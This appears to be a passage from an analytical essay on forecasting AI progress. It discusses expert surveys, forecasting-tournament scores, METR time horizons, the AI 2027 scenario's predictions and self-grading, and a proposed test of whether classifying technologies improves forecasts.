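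Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Rewording the question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, so these dates are imprecise. The direction of the changes is more informative. Well-calibrated forecasters should move their estimates earlier about as often as later, so experts who keep moving AI dates earlier have probably been underestimating the rate of progress.

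In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies forecasting tournaments, asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) how likely AI was to achieve certain results by mid-2025. The institute has since scored some of these forecasts, and its "Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament" (2025) reports the probabilities both groups had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

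| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On these four results, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The comparison is harsh because all four events happened and depended on the same progress in language models, so anyone who always expected fast progress would have scored very well.

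The same participants were too optimistic about climate technologies, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so their errors differed by type of technology. A forecaster who had known this in 2022 could have raised the AI forecasts and lowered the climate forecasts. Malhotra and Schmidt's scheme, which predicts slow progress for complex and customised plants, would have supported at least the second correction.

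The institute now runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its panellists have forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026, and nobody can score those forecasts until then. The result will depend on the curve METR fits to its data, so a change in METR's statistical method could change which panellists were right. The 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/*β*), where *β* is the steepness of the curve. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is four hours when *β* is 1 and about 2 hours 50 minutes when *β* is 0.8.

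### AI 2027 and its grades

"AI 2027" (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which AI can do the work of the best programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence follows within a year. In a supporting forecast, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to the length they thought AI would need to match those programmers. They then accounted for AI speeding up research.

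They also gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The table starts from 15 minutes, METR's original estimate of the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Time since the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 months | 10 hours | 38 hours |
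| 36 months | 64 hours | About 9,900 hours, or five working years |
| 45 months | 256 hours | Infinite |

The choice of class has little effect on the forecast in the first year but almost entirely determines it by the third. On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the curve reaches infinity after ten times the first doubling time, whatever the starting horizon. In 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal objected that even a far less capable starting model would have given nearly the same date. Lifland and Jurkovic argued for some acceleration because a system that can handle a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one. But that argument doesn't establish the 10% figure, and adding a separate research speed-up risks counting some of the same acceleration twice.

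In "Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions" (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman programmer would become about 35, moving the date from March 2027 to around March 2028.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that AI agents would score 65% by mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that score in November, almost eight months after the scenario was published instead of about three. AI 2027 also predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best model had reached only about 81% by the end of November.

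Progress looks different when measured by METR's 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was one hour on METR's newer tasks. If the horizon had doubled every 4.5 months from that model's release, it would have reached about six hours by February 2026, when METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's error ranges make this a weak test, but it shows that the grade depends on which predictions are included. The project also graded itself, and an independent assessor might choose different predictions.

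The project has changed its forecasts considerably since then. In December 2025, the forecasters used a new model and expected coding to be automated several years later than under the old one, mainly because they expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. In April 2026, they moved their dates earlier. Both times, they mainly considered how fast AI would improve, not whether it belonged to a slower class of technology.

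### Scenarios without probabilities

Governments and international bodies often prefer to describe several possible paths. The OECD's "Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030" (2026) considers four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, covers a similar range. These paths roughly match classes from taxonomies. A stall resembles the top of an S-curve, continued progress resembles a steady exponential, and acceleration resembles a technology with strong research feedback.

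Neither publication assigns probabilities to the paths, so almost any outcome would be consistent with them. Suppose forecasts were scored by adding up the squared errors for all four of the OECD's paths, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who gave each path 25% would score 0.75. One who gave 60% to a single path and divided the rest equally would score 0.21 if that path occurred and 1.15 if another did. Only the second forecaster claims to know something about AI's class, and she risks a worse score by doing so.

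The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to a forecast that can be scored. It describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asks experts to predict what share of the panel will vote that each one happened. In the first results, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The vote will produce a number to compare with the forecast, though it will still depend on the panel's opinion at the time.

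In a review drafted by language models and checked by researchers, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios, much as military planners prepare for contingencies without agreeing on how likely they are. This is a sensible way to decide what to prepare for, but scenarios without probabilities don't reduce the shortage of resolved forecasts, which the review lists among the field's main weaknesses.

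They also object that forecasters draw on too few disciplines and that nobody independent routinely tests the influential models. They recommend adding historians of technology and econometricians, but suggest that research on technology costs, innovation cycles and hype would become more directly relevant if AI progress stalled. This seems too narrow, because Farmer and Lafond's model describes steady improvement and its uncertainty, so it applies at least as well if progress continues.

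### Wrong class or wrong rate

A forecast can fail even if the forecaster chose the right class. The table classifies several failures, some of them from earlier sections.

| Forecast | What happened | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores about 13% on MATH by June 2022 | It scored about 50% | Rate too slow |
| Time horizons keep doubling every seven months from GPT-5 to March 2026 | METR measured more than twice the forecast | Rate too slow |
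| AI agents score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025 | They did so in November 2025 | Rate too fast |
| Internet use levels off at about 72% of people | It reached about 92% in the United States | Ceiling too low |
| Time horizons follow Ge and colleagues' simple logistic curve | They passed its ceiling within months | Wrong class, or ceiling far too low |
| Airliners keep getting faster as in the 1960s | The fastest flights became slower | Wrong class |

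The first row comes from professional forecasters whom the researcher Jacob Steinhardt recruited in August 2021, when the best score was about 7%. They expected the odds of solving a problem to double, but the odds rose about 14-fold.

One way to separate the two errors is to re-estimate the rate of the forecaster's type of curve from the later data. If the new curve fits well, the rate was wrong. A faster exponential would have fitted the time horizons up to March 2026 reasonably well, but no positive growth rate can fit airliner speeds after Concorde. This test is less decisive for S-curves, because the analyst can usually make them fit by raising the ceiling. To make this type of curve testable, the forecaster has to state beforehand how high the ceiling could be.

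Most of the failed AI forecasts in the table got the rate of progress wrong. The table is a small selection, so it can't show how common each error is, but it suggests that classification can't correct every error. The forecasts in the first two rows already assumed rates that were too slow, so averaging those rates with the rates of slower technologies would have made both forecasts less accurate.

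### The missing test

A direct test would compare forecasts of the same technologies made with and without knowing each technology's class. Researchers would draw the technologies at random from a list compiled without regard to their later progress. They would collect, say, the first eight years of data for each and hide the rest. Independent assessors would then assign classes by written rules. If two assessors often disagreed, forecasters could not rely on the classes in practice.

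An assessor who reads "solar panel" already knows that prices fell, so hiding the later data isn't enough. The researchers could also remove names and dates and describe only the design, the early measurements and the type of organisation involved. A language model would be a poor substitute for the assessor, since its training data probably includes the later history.

Each technology would then need four forecasts, all from the same starting date and for the same later years.

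| Forecast | What it uses | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Own trend | The technology's first eight years | It is what a forecaster can do without other technologies |
| Pooled | Its own trend and the average of all the others | It shows what any information from other technologies adds |
| Classified | Its own trend and the average of its class | It shows whether the class adds more than the pooled average |
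| Shuffled | The same, with the class labels mixed up at random | It shows how much of an apparent gain is luck |

The comparison must include a pooled forecast because Sood and colleagues improved their forecasts by combining technologies without sorting them into classes. If a classified forecast beat only the technology's own trend, the improvement might come from the pooling rather than the classification. The researchers should also score capability, cost and adoption separately, and count each technology once, however many years of data it has.

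The test would need a large sample. Suppose classification reduces the average error by one-fifth of the standard deviation of the reduction across technologies. Researchers would then need about 196 technologies for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual significance level. With Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, they could reliably detect only a gain about twice as large.

Researchers have done parts of this test. Farmer and Lafond, like Sood and colleagues, scored forecasts against later data but did not sort technologies into classes. Singh and colleagues used patents to estimate how fast a technology improves, but did not test whether this worked better than using early performance data. Fye and colleagues recorded maturity and complexity but had no trend forecasts for comparison. Sood and colleagues came closest to making the comparison this test needs, and Singh and colleagues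 to the classification, but nobody seems to have combined the two.

AI researchers could run a smaller version without reconstructing the past. They could take 100 current benchmarks, classify them by features such as whether a computer can check the answers, and publish forecasts made with and without the classes. Results would arrive within a year or two. But Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so the researchers would have to choose difficult ones. Most scores would also come from the same few models, so a single strong release could raise nearly all of them at once. The 100 benchmarks would therefore provide much less evidence than 100 separate technologies.
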